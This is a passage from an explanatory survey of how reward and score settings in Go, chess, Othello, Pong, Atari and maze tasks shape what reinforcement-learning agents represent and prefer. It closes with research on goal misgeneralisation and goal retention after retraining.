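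The reward determines which mistakes training penalizes. Suppose that in Go, one final move wins by half a point and another wins by fifty. If the reward depends only on winning, both final positions have a value of +1, so a model that swapped them would produce exactly the same updates as a correct one. If the reward is the points margin, the values are 0.5 and 50, and swapping the positions is a serious error.

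An agent trained only to win still has to keep track of points to predict who will win, because a ten-point lead in the middle of the game is safer than a one-point lead. It can stop tracking them without hurting its predictions only when the result is settled. Slack moves may also happen, then, because the network no longer represents the difference in points.

Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and value functions narrows the choice of models until only the correct one remains. For a known reward, with S states, A actions, m sufficiently different policies and k sufficiently different value functions, the number of independent quantities that the model can still get wrong is at most

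S × (S × A − m × k)

With 10 states, 3 actions and three policies, five value functions leave at most 10 × (30 − 15) = 150 such quantities, and ten value functions leave none. An agent that has to evaluate many policies with many value functions therefore has much less room for harmless mistakes than an agent with one of each.

The theorem shows which errors a model could contain without affecting the chosen updates, but it doesn't imply that a trained network will contain them. Grimm and colleagues expected the principle to matter most when a model has limited capacity. In their small test environments, models built for value equivalence did better than models fitted to predict every transition, especially when capacity was limited. A large network may have room to keep information it doesn't need. AlphaZero receives the exact rules, so it doesn't have to learn a model of the game that could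 contain errors. The theory therefore applies to AlphaZero only by analogy, to what the network retains about a position while computing the policy and the value estimate.

*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2021) illustrates the loss of information with a grid of nine squares, drawing on a distinction made by Lehnert and colleagues. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the right-hand column. It can treat every square alike when choosing the best action, because moving right is always correct, but it has to know which column it is in to predict its discounted reward. If the goal moves to the middle column, an agent that learned to distinguish the columns can reuse what it learned, but one that merged them cannot tell when to stop moving right.

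AlphaZero's network learns both to choose moves and to predict the reward. In the grid, predicting the reward requires an agent to tell the columns apart only because the reward is discounted. Without a discount, an agent that always reaches the right-hand column can expect a reward of exactly 1 from every square. AlphaZero doesn't discount, so the correct value estimate is 1 for every position that it is certain to win.

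### What MuZero's model retains

Several later studies found that MuZero's model captures a good deal of the environment when trained on reward, but is less reliable when play departs from what the agent usually does.

Some of the evidence that a lot survives comes from Mountain Car, a very simple task in which an agent must drive an underpowered car up a hill by rocking back and forth. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) compares the network's internal states with the car's true states and finds that MuZero recovered essential parts of the car's dynamics, although it trained on only a single reward number. But Mountain Car is a favourable case, because an agent can hardly predict when it will reach the top without tracking how the car moves.

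*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 agents on each of two small control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. It measured the gap between the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions and the rewards the sequence produced. The gap was larger for longer sequences and for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This resembles the pattern in the tandem experiments two years earlier, although here the agent had generated its own data.

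He and colleagues then made MuZero search with its learned model but without its policy to suggest moves. This failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout but worked to some degree in Cart Pole. When they restored the policy, it guided the search towards familiar actions, for which the model was more accurate. MuZero can therefore perform well with a model that is badly wrong about actions it seldom considers. Since the score setting influences which actions those are, two agents trained with different settings could have equally useful models that are wrong about different actions. He and colleagues didn't vary the score or study board games, so this last inference remains untested.

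In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero agents on 9×9 Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku and three Atari games. They attached a decoder, a second network that reconstructs the board from MuZero's internal state. The decoder placed the stones accurately for positions from the agent's latest self-play games, but showed several blurry stones in the wrong places for positions from its earliest games. The reconstructions also became blurrier when MuZero predicted many moves ahead, with clear errors after 20 moves.

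A stronger agent no longer plays the early positions, so the drop in quality is what one would expect if a network best represents the positions its current preferences lead it to. But the decoder limits what we can conclude about reward from this experiment. Guei and colleagues trained it together with MuZero and added the reconstruction error to the training loss, so training directly pushed the network to keep the whole board in its internal state. In both board games, the agents with decoders were slightly stronger than those without, which shows that MuZero can retain the board and still play well. The experiment doesn't show that the reward alone would have made MuZero retain it.

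### Two ways to train an Othello network

In Othello, training data seems to have changed what a network learned about the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained networks, called Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in game records. The networks received only the moves, not the board or the rules. One network trained on games of random legal moves and another on championship games.

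The researchers then used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Here, the probes predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares for the network trained on random games, 9.4 per cent for the one trained on championship games, and about 26 per cent for an untrained network.

The network trained on championship games represented the board less accurately than the one trained on random games, but much of the difference could be because the championship collection contained only about 140,000 games and the random collection 20 million. The type of games could also matter. Random games reach a wide range of positions, and predicting which moves are legal requires an accurate board. Strong players reach a narrower range, and many of their moves can be predicted from familiar openings.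 Both networks were trained to predict the next move, and neither was rewarded for winning. The comparison is therefore evidence that the choice of games affects what a network represents, but it doesn't show whether training a network to win does. A fairer test would use equal numbers of games and add a third network trained by self-play.

Probes also don't show whether a network will use the board when it faces a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this by training sequence models on one task, training them a little more on another, and examining how the models handled unseen cases of the new task. When models trained on Othello moves had to reconstruct boards, they often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal next moves as the right one. A model trained on the paths of planets predicted those paths well, but when the researchers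 trained it further to predict the forces between bodies, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation.

From Grimm and colleagues' theory, one would expect something like the Othello result. A network that only has to predict the next legal move doesn't need to distinguish between two boards with the same legal moves, just as an agent rewarded only for winning doesn't need to distinguish between a half-point win and a fifty-point win. The new task then reveals that the network hasn't learned the distinction. But Vafa and colleagues studied prediction, and a network that has to win games would need to distinguish between many of those boards because they can have different winners.

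### The case that strong agents converge

There is a good argument that the choice of score setting doesn't matter much once agents are strong. The settings discussed here all convert the same final position into a number. In Go, an agent needs to predict which groups of stones will survive whether its reward is based on the winner or the margin. In chess, an agent penalised for draws needs to recognise drawn endgames at least as well as one that isn't, so that it can avoid them. The rules determine these facts, and an agent that gets them wrong will score badly under any sensible setting.

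Competition should also gradually remove an agent's blind spots as it improves, because an agent that misjudges a class of endgames is vulnerable to any opponent that steers towards them. On this view, different rewards might lead agents to learn the same things in a different order, or to choose differently when several moves are good, but their knowledge would grow more alike as they approached perfect play.

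The best evidence for convergence comes from probes of AlphaZero. According to ChessBase, a DeepMind and Google Brain team searched the network for a wide range of human chess concepts and could predict many of them accurately once the network was well trained. The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from the features that Stockfish used. Material became important early, rising rapidly around 32,000 training steps, then lost some of its importance as subtler features such as king safety gained. Human players learn in a similar order, starting with material.

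Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, connects this study with the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different learners settle on many of the same concepts because those concepts are useful for understanding the world. Mini points out that the researchers roughly recovered the standard piece values when they predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from human-readable features. Those values are nine for a queen, five for a rook, three each for a bishop and a knight, and one for a pawn. AlphaZero had not learned from any human games. Mini adds that the result isn't very surprising, since chess is something of a toy example.

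Research on the connection game Hex suggests a possible reason for convergence. Lovering and colleagues probed an AlphaZero agent at 21 stages of training for nine patterns that Hex players learn, such as the bridge. To check that a probe was detecting the pattern and not just memorising stones, they compared it with one trained on boards whose cells they had rearranged in a fixed, arbitrary way. The network had encoded the patterns by the end of training. In separate tests of whether the agent could use a pattern to win, it succeeded earlier in training with tree search than with its policy alone. The concepts therefore seem to have come from looking ahead under the rules of Hex, with the network learning them afterwards. If so, changing the score would leave an important source of the concepts in place, because the search would still follow the same rules.

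This evidence supports the claim that strong agents learn the main facts of a game, but it is much weaker support for the claim that they do so *whatever their reward*, because the chess networks all had AlphaZero's usual rewards and the Hex agent was rewarded only for the result. The researchers also looked for concepts that people had already named. A Go agent rewarded for points and one rewarded for winning might differ in some unnamed distinction they draw between won positions, and a probe for named concepts would miss it. A network can also encode a fact without acting on it. Lovering and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the agent's play, but they did not show that errors in representing a pattern caused errors in using it.

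Strong play doesn't strictly require concepts. Endgame tablebases play perfectly but contain nothing that corresponds to king safety. A network is far too small to store chess position by position, so it has to generalise, and familiar concepts are one good way to do that. How much the need to generalise limits the alternatives is an empirical question. The four AlphaZero runs that disagreed sharply about the Ruy Lopez show that agents with shared concepts can still make very different choices, which then affect what each agent practises.

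Richens, Abel and colleagues made a more formal version of the convergence argument in *General agents need world models* (2025). They proved that an agent that performs well enough on a varied enough set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer could recover this model from the agent's choices. The better the agent performs and the longer the goals it can handle, the more accurate the recovered model must be.

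The theorem applies to agents that take a goal as an input and can pursue many different ones. It also assumes that the agent observes its environment completely, and that the environment has a finite number of states, fixed dynamics and a route from every state to every other. AlphaZero takes no goal as an input and pursues one objective in every game. Chess also fails the last assumption, because the only way back from a capture is to start a new game. A second result in the same paper is that an agent concerned only with immediate outcomes needs no model of its environment. These results agree with Grimm and colleagues' finding five years earlier that the more goals or scores an agent has to serve, the less its model can leave out. The theorem doesn't cover an agent trained under a single score. Such an agent might still learn everything that a general agent would, but the theorem gives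 no reason to expect it.

### One representation for every reward

An agent trained for one score may leave things out of what it learns, so a trainer could instead try to have it learn everything first and choose the reward later. One such method, forward-backward representation learning, explores an environment without any reward and learns which situations each kind of behaviour leads to. Given a reward afterwards, it produces a policy without further training. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) examines whether this can work for every possible reward.

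The method is exact only if its representation has at least as many dimensions as the environment has combinations of state and action. A toy game with 1,000 positions and 30 moves in each would require 30,000 dimensions. With fewer, the method's estimates of the best achievable value can be arbitrarily far off for some rewards. When states and actions vary continuously, no finite number of dimensions is enough.

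Zheng and colleagues also found that the method's representation and policies depend on each other, and that the standard proof of convergence doesn't apply. Self-play has a similar loop between the value estimates and the games. They removed the loop in their method by learning the representation for one fixed policy and then improving on that policy once. In a simple test, this reached the correct representation with errors about 100,000 times smaller, and across ten control tasks it improved performance on new rewards by 24 per cent on average. However, a single improvement on a fixed policy may not reach the best possible play.

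The impossibility result covers every possible reward, including one given only for a particular move in a particular position. Chess score settings are a tiny subset that differ only in the values they assign to a win, a draw and a loss. For a fixed way of playing, an agent that knew the chances of each outcome from a position could calculate the position's value under 3/1/0, or with any other value for a draw, by simple arithmetic. So Zheng and colleagues' result doesn't imply that agents trained under different chess scores must have very different knowledge.

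However, this conversion is only reliable for a fixed way of playing. In the earlier example, where White could repeat moves for a draw or play on, the midpoint agent always repeats, so it learns that the position is drawn 100 per cent of the time. Under football scoring, that converts to 1 point, but playing on would give White 1.10. The estimate is accurate for the games the agent plays, but too low for the position under the better move. Finding that move requires data on what happens when White plays on, which the agent has rarely had a reason to collect.

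## Agents of one game trained under different scores

Between 2015 and 2022, several research groups trained agents on the same or nearly the same game under different scores. The agents usually played differently. But most groups also changed something else or reported no repeat runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the score.

### A Go agent trained on points

Pasqualini and colleagues built Leela Zero Score to test whether an AlphaGo Zero-style agent could be trained on points. Go programmers used to say this wouldn't work, because a single point can change the winner and they expected that to make training unstable. Pasqualini and colleagues found no published evidence either way. They took Leela Zero, an open-source reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero, moved it from the full 19×19 board to a 9×9 one, and replaced the win-or-loss target with the final margin in points.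 They also removed resignation and a rule that let a player stop as soon as passing would win, because an agent rewarded for points should play on while it can still gain some.

In each training cycle, the best network so far played 2,000 games against itself, and a new network trained on the games from recent cycles. The new network then played 400 games against the best one and replaced it if it won at least 55 per cent. The team stopped after 1.4 million self-play games, when 40 cycles in a row had produced no replacement.

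Training pushed each network towards larger margins, but under this promotion test a network could replace its predecessor only by winning more often. A candidate that won half its games by 20 points and lost the other half by 2 would have been ahead by 9 points a game on average but failed the test. The researchers chose the test because they wanted a network that won games by maximising its score. It may have hidden some of the effect of the points reward. The run also ended when the win rate stopped improving, and margins could still have been growing at that point.

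Carlo Metta, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's authors, played 15 games against the best network and won 14. The network searched 400 positions per move in ten games and 20,000 in the other five, one of which it won. The team describes the network's style as direct and aggressive. It gained a clear advantage several times but still lost. In balanced positions, it repeatedly overreached by playing for a larger margin instead of a narrow win.

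A points reward could well cause overreaching, since it favours any gamble that raises the average margin, even one that lowers the chance of winning. But an agent that overrated its own attacks would look the same. The team could have separated the two explanations by comparing the margins the agent predicted when it began such attacks with the margins it got. Accurate predictions would point to a disposition, and inflated ones to a lack of knowledge. The paper calls the attacks self-delusional, which suggests that the predictions were inflated, but it doesn't report this comparison.

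The agent also seemed to avoid giving up a few stones for a better final result, and it failed to foresee its opponent's sacrifices. The researchers conclude that its reward left it unable to sacrifice points to improve its winning chances. But a good sacrifice in Go often gains more points elsewhere than it loses, so an agent that misses it does worse under a points reward too. Failing to foresee the opponent's sacrifices is also a gap in knowledge. Metta knew how the agent had learned, which may have influenced how the team interpreted its style.

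The team also matched the agent against networks from SAI, which had learned from wins and losses. They rated the networks on the Elo scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. The last column below shows what the Elo formula predicts if Leela Zero Score is rated 2,986, the value that fits its result against the third network.

| Approximate rating of SAI network | Games won by Leela Zero Score | Predicted by the Elo formula |
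|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 2,500 | 92.5% | 94% |
| 3,000 | 48% | 48% |
| 3,500 | 15.5% | 5% |

Leela Zero Score won three times as many games as predicted against the strongest of these networks, but lost every game against another SAI network that was also rated 3,500. A single rating therefore describes it poorly. Pasqualini and colleagues put it about 1,500 points below SAI and calculate that it would win less than one game in 5,000 against SAI's strongest network. Leela Zero Score was clearly much weaker, but the exact odds are doubtful because they come from the ratings rather than from games played.

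The reward may not be the main reason Leela Zero Score was weaker. The comparison used one run of each program, and although Pasqualini and colleagues describe the two training pipelines as the same, *SAI* describes several differences. SAI promoted new networks without a test match and trained partly on branched games, with varied komi. Its network also received extra information about illegal moves and about groups of stones close to capture. Its self-play search grew to 850 positions per move, while Leela Zero Score, with fewer than 60 promotions, would have stayed at 400 or below on its published schedule. Network size can't explain the weakness, because Leela Zero Score ended with the larger network. A fairer comparison would run Leela Zero Score's pipeline several times with each reward.

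### Slack moves under blind review

*SAI* also reports a blind comparison with Leela Zero. In July 2019, the team had a strong Leela Zero network play 200 games as White against a much weaker SAI network, and Leela Zero won them all. SAI's strongest network had won 194 of 200 games in the same role. The team drew 20 wins at random from each set, shuffled them and removed the names. Two strong amateurs then independently estimated the final margins and looked for suboptimal moves by the winner.

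They found no slack moves in 18 of SAI's 20 games and in 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI won by 16.0 points on average and Leela Zero by 6.3. The paper gives a p-value of 0.013 for the difference in slack moves, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 0.03. This is reasonably good evidence that SAI made fewer slack moves in its wins than Leela Zero did in its own.

However, both programs had learned from wins and losses, so the review didn't compare a points reward with a win reward. SAI's training differed in its varied komi and branched games, and in the reviewed games its search used a setting that makes it seek points. That setting could explain most of the gap. SAI's three strongest networks, playing White against the same opponent, won by an average of 7.5 points without the setting and 16.6 with it, by the program's own estimates. The sample also included only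 SAI's wins, leaving out its six losses.

### Pong, from competition to cooperation

In the video game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and a player scores when the other misses. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents to play it under nine score settings. Each agent was a deep Q-network, which acts directly on its value estimates without tree search, like the Atari agents in the tandem experiments.

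A player who missed the ball always received −1. The other player received ρ, which the team varied from +1, as in ordinary Pong, to −1, which penalises both players whenever the ball goes out. After training, each pair played ten test games:

| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
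| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

Fully competitive agents served quickly and often bounced the ball off the walls, while fully cooperative agents sent it straight across and kept it in play for hundreds of hits. In some of these rallies, both paddles moved to the top edge of the screen and stayed there. This position makes a miss less likely because the agents occasionally act at random, and a random move at the edge can shift a paddle in only one direction.

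The serving times follow from the arithmetic of the rewards. Every setting in the table equals the ordinary Pong reward multiplied by a and increased by b:

a = (1 + ρ) / 2 and b = (ρ − 1) / 2

For ρ = 0.5, a is 0.75 and b is −0.25, so scoring earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and missing earns −0.75 − 0.25 = −1. The agents receive b at every point. If they received it only once, at the end of the game, the best play would be the same for every ρ above −1. Two equally good players each win half the points, so each point is worth b to them on average. When ρ is below 1, b is negative, and both players do better by delaying the next serve. A serve that happens only through random actions takes a little over 400 frames on average. Serving times at ρ = 0 and below are close to that or longer, so these agents had learned not to serve.

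By this reasoning, the agents at ρ = 0.5 should have avoided serving too, but they served almost as quickly as in ordinary Pong, probably because they overestimated their future rewards. In the competitive setting, both agents predicted a reward near +0.5 in most situations, although two equal players should expect about zero. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that agents with more accurate estimates might cooperate at higher values of ρ. The inaccurate estimates could therefore have hidden an effect of the agents' reward.

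The result at ρ = 0, in the middle of the table, is harder to explain. An agent still loses a point for a miss, so both agents have an incentive to return the ball, yet they hit it less often than agents under any other setting. This could be chance. The researchers report how much the results varied across the ten test games, but not whether a second pair trained with the same setting would behave similarly. The averages for the two most cooperative settings are also unstable, because only some rallies settled into the pattern that kept the ball in play almost indefinitely.

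The team changed the reward for both players at once, so long rallies could depend as much on the partner as on the agent's own tendency. Pairing a cooperative agent with a competitive one would help to separate the two influences. It would also help to know whether a cooperative agent can play a winning shot. It had no reason to practise one, so its straight passes could reflect a lack of skill as well as a preference.

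### Clipped and unclipped rewards in Atari games

Other Atari games award points on very different scales. To handle this, DeepMind clipped the rewards for its original deep Q-network (DQN), replacing any reward above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet is worth far less, but after clipping each counts as 1. An agent trained this way maximises how often it is rewarded rather than how many points it gets. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, because no reward is larger than 1.

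van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, wanted to train agents on the real scores. The difficulty was that large targets cause large changes to the network. When the targets double, the changes to its lower layers become four times as large, so a step size that suits one game ruins learning in another. Their method, Pop-Art, tracks the targets' average μ and spread σ, and trains the network on rescaled targets:

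rescaled target = (target − μ) / σ

Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer to keep its predictions the same. Suppose the network outputs 0.5 when μ is 100 and σ is 40, so it predicts 120 points. If μ rises to 110 and σ to 50, the adjusted layer outputs 0.2, and the prediction is still 120. The rescaling doesn't change how the agent ranks its actions, so the agent still pursues the real score.

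Van Hasselt and colleagues trained agents with clipping and agents with Pop-Art on 57 games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the Pop-Art agent actively hunted ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot a mothership, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. This safer approach scored more over a whole game, even though the Pop-Art agent was the one trained on real points. The team attributes this result partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which both agents used. It halves the weight of a reward 69 decisions away, so neither agent looks more than a dozen or so seconds ahead.

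The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of the 57 games. Its normalised score was higher by a median of 0.4 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent, so a few large gains account for most of the average improvement.

Pop-Art both removes the clipping and changes how the network learns, and either change could have caused these differences. The researchers also trained agents on real scores without Pop-Art, but the typical size of the updates then varied more than a millionfold between games, and no step size suited them all. They didn't report results for Pop-Art with clipped rewards, which would have isolated the effect of clipping.

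*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) includes that combination for a different type of agent, a single network that learned all 57 games. When the network used Pop-Art, its median score was 110 per cent of human performance with clipping and 101 per cent without. When it didn't, the medians were about 60 per cent with clipping and close to zero without. Pop-Art's rescaling therefore mattered much more to the median score than clipping did. But agents with very different habits can reach similar scores, so the median doesn't show how these agents played.

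The Ms. Pac-Man result is still good evidence that the reward changed behaviour. Clipping sets the rewards for a ghost and a pellet to 1, so the agent has no reason to value the ghost more, and rescaling alone couldn't make the two rewards differ. The clipped agent could have recognised ghosts perfectly well and correctly valued them no more than pellets under its own reward. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes clipped agents as unable to distinguish large rewards from small ones, but this need not mean that they couldn't tell ghosts from pellets.

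Agents trained on clipped rewards often score well because many Atari games reward a player for collecting lots of things, whatever each is worth. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) makes this point and also gives examples of games where getting more clipped reward means getting less real reward. Later agents trained on unclipped rewards, such as DeepMind's Agent57, mostly used a function that compresses large values instead of cutting them off.

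### Chess in which stalemate wins

The most relevant comparison for AlphaZero comes from a study of chess rules. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained the program from scratch on ordinary chess and nine variants, each with the same settings for a million training steps. They were looking for rule changes that might make top-level chess livelier and weren't studying rewards. But AlphaZero's reward comes from the rules, so a rule that changes the result of a final position also changes the score the program is trained on.

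Most of the variants change the legal moves as well, so an agent trained on one has different things to learn, whatever its reward. In Torpedo chess, for example, pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board. The variant that the study calls Stalemate=win keeps the legal moves of ordinary chess and changes only the reward for stalemate, which occurs when a player has no legal move but isn't in check. In ordinary chess, stalemate is a draw and both players get 0. In Stalemate=win, the player who forces it gets +1 and the other gets −1. The rewards still add up to zero, so AlphaZero's search works as before.

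However, changing this reward, unlike changing the value of a draw, also changes which positions are won. A king and two knights can't force checkmate against a lone king, but they can force stalemate. An agent that has learned to treat this endgame as a draw would be right in ordinary chess and wrong in the variant. Agents trained on the two games could know equally well how to trap the king, but they would have to learn different facts about who wins. If a trainer changed only the value of a draw, the endgame would still be drawn, and the agents would differ only in the value they assigned to that result.

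The variant produced fewer draws than ordinary chess and a slightly larger advantage for White. At one second per move, White scored 53.0 per cent in the variant and 51.8 per cent in ordinary chess, over 10,000 games each. At one minute per move, the figures were 51.1 and 50.8 per cent over 1,000 games each, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The new rule turns some draws into wins even if both players choose the same moves, so the drop in draws doesn't show that the agent became more eager to win.

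The researchers also estimated how much each piece contributed to winning, taking a pawn as 1:

| Piece | Ordinary chess | Stalemate=win |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3.05 | 2.95 |
| Bishop | 3.33 | 3.13 |
| Rook | 5.63 | 4.76 |
| Queen | 9.5 | 8.96 |

All four pieces are worth less relative to a pawn in the variant, possibly because an extra pawn wins more often when the defender can't escape with a stalemate. But Tomašev and colleagues call the values similar to those of ordinary chess and warn against treating them as a gold standard. They calculated the values by predicting the results of fast games from the pieces on the board, so the values show which advantages led to wins but don't directly measure what the agent preferred.

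In the variant, 37.2 per cent of decisive games ended in stalemate. That figure overstates how much the rule mattered, because AlphaZero often chose stalemate when it could also have given checkmate. Both earn +1, so the reward can't explain this choice. The choice resembles the slack moves of Go agents that get no extra reward for a larger win. In another variant, which lets players capture their own pieces, AlphaZero occasionally captured its own queen, mostly in positions it was already winning.

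The agents' openings are the best place to look for a difference in style, because stalemate is still a long way off. The team sampled opening sequences from one agent's policy and measured how much less likely they were under another's, using natural-log units called nats. A difference of 1 nat means about 2.7 times less likely. A typical opening from the ordinary agent was about 13 times less likely under the Stalemate=win agent's policy, a difference of 2.59 nats. This was the smallest difference from ordinary chess among the variants they compared, while letting pawns move sideways gave 24.23 nats.

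Chance differences between runs could account for much of those 2.59 nats. The four AlphaZero runs that split over the Ruy Lopez had the same rules and reward, yet their disagreement over that one move amounts to about 2 nats in games that reach the position. Tomašev and colleagues' ordinary-chess agent strongly preferred 3…Nf6, which starts the Berlin Defence, but another run might have preferred 3…a6. They compared one policy for each set of rules, so they can't separate the effect of the stalemate rule from variation between runs.

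None of these experiments changed only the value of a draw in ordinary chess.

| Comparison | What was varied | What differed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero Score and SAI, 9×9 Go | Training on points or on wins | The points agent was much weaker and overreached in balanced positions | One run of each; different training pipelines; promotion by wins; gaps in knowledge |
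| SAI and Leela Zero, blind review | Komi and starting positions in training; points-seeking search during play | SAI made fewer slack moves and won by more | Both learned from wins; the search setting may explain most of the gap; the sample left out losses |
| Pong | Reward for scoring, from +1 to −1 | Length of rallies, angle of shots, delay before serving | Both partners changed together; no repeat runs reported; inaccurate value estimates |
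| Atari | Clipped or real scores | Ghost hunting in Ms. Pac-Man; choice of targets in Time Pilot | Pop-Art also changed how the network learned; short planning horizon |
| Chess with stalemate as a win | Reward for stalemate | Fewer draws, lower piece values, somewhat different openings | The rule changes which positions are won; chance differences between runs |

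## What survives when the objective changes

The agents compared so far each kept one score setting throughout training, so they can't show what happens to a tendency when the reward changes. One experiment did retrain agents on a second goal, using coloured shapes in a maze instead of a board game. It built on an earlier finding that agents can learn the wrong goal even when their reward never changes.

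### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, a clear case of goal misgeneralisation. In training, going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour either goal.

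The agents do pick up some coins, because a coin often lies on the way. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it 55.50 per cent of the time. The trained agent may have gained the extra few points just by dying or getting stuck less often.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the value estimate and the policy separately. The value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference to it. When they let the character pass through the end wall, the value estimate peaked just before the wall, but the policy kept moving the character right and through it all 114 times. The same training had left two different tendencies in one agent. AlphaZero's policy learns from a search that uses the value estimates,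 which should keep the two more consistent, but anyone looking for traces of an old objective would still have to check both.

In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for the chests. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Both this agent and the Hex agent, which favored bridges, kept using a means to an end where it no longer helped.

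These experiments show that an agent can acquire a goal its trainer didn't intend. They don't test whether that goal would survive further training, because the reward stayed the same and the agents weren't learning during the tests.

### One goal after another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, changed their agents' goal. The agents saw an 8×8 maze from above and had to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of +1, and every other step gave −0.1. There were 12 possible goals, combining three colours (black, red or blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring).

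The researchers trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black goals. The main analysis uses these 108 agents, 12 original and 96 retrained. The full set of 298 also includes agents trained in mazes that could contain a distractor, a worthless second object.

For the tests, Brown and Young placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. They added a new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on every pair.

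The agents had never had to choose between most of these objects in training, so their choices might have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like an Elo rating with the objects as players. Such scores can only describe consistent choices. If an agent picks a red cross over a blue ring at odds of three to one, and the blue ring over a black plus at two to one, it must pick the red cross over the black plus at six to one. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Averaged over the full set of agents, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, where the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points.

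The scores therefore summarise the agents' preferences well. Brown and Young average the scores of all objects that share a feature, such as being red, and call the result the value of that feature to the agent. They infer this value from the agent's choices, so it differs from the network's value estimate.

Retrained agents kept some of what they had learned to value in the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. To check that this came from the first goal, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of that goal, such as its colour. Both groups had the same amount of training in each stage. Agents valued a feature much more if it had been part of their first goal, whether or not their first and second goals shared another feature.

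When the two goals shared a feature, retrained agents valued that feature more than agents trained only on the second goal, and valued the new feature less. An agent that had learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. The order of the goals therefore made a clear difference when they shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

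Some features were easier to learn than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, crosses mattered most, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, mattered least. But this ranking may be specific to this set-up. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went by colour, choosing the gem 89 per cent of the time.

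### How the values add up

Brown and Young explain these results with a model that they call latent policy gradients. It doesn't simulate the network, which has 4.8 million parameters. Instead, it keeps track of about ten numbers for each agent, written w, and adjusts them through the same sequence of goals. The value of an object is

value = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others. The matrix S is the same for every agent. It sets how readily each feature gains value and how far learning about one feature spills over to others.

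In each stage, the model raises the value of the current goal until it reaches a target, 1/τ. If it started from w₀, it ends at

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The numerator is the shortfall, or how far the goal's value still is from the target. The rest of the formula divides that shortfall among the goal's features. Geometrically, each stage projects w onto the surface where the current goal's value equals the target, which means it moves w there by the shortest route.

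If all values start at 0, the target is 1, the agent learns every feature's value at the same rate, and updating one value doesn't change another, then an agent trained on a red cross splits a shortfall of 1 equally, giving red and cross 0.5 each. When the agent switches to a red ring, red already contributes 0.5, so the shortfall is only 0.5 and red and ring each gain 0.25.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
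|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red ring | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three effects appear in the middle row. Cross keeps its 0.5 because nothing in the second stage involves crosses. Red rises to 0.75. Ring reaches only 0.25, half of what it would reach if training started from scratch, because red already supplied half of the required total.
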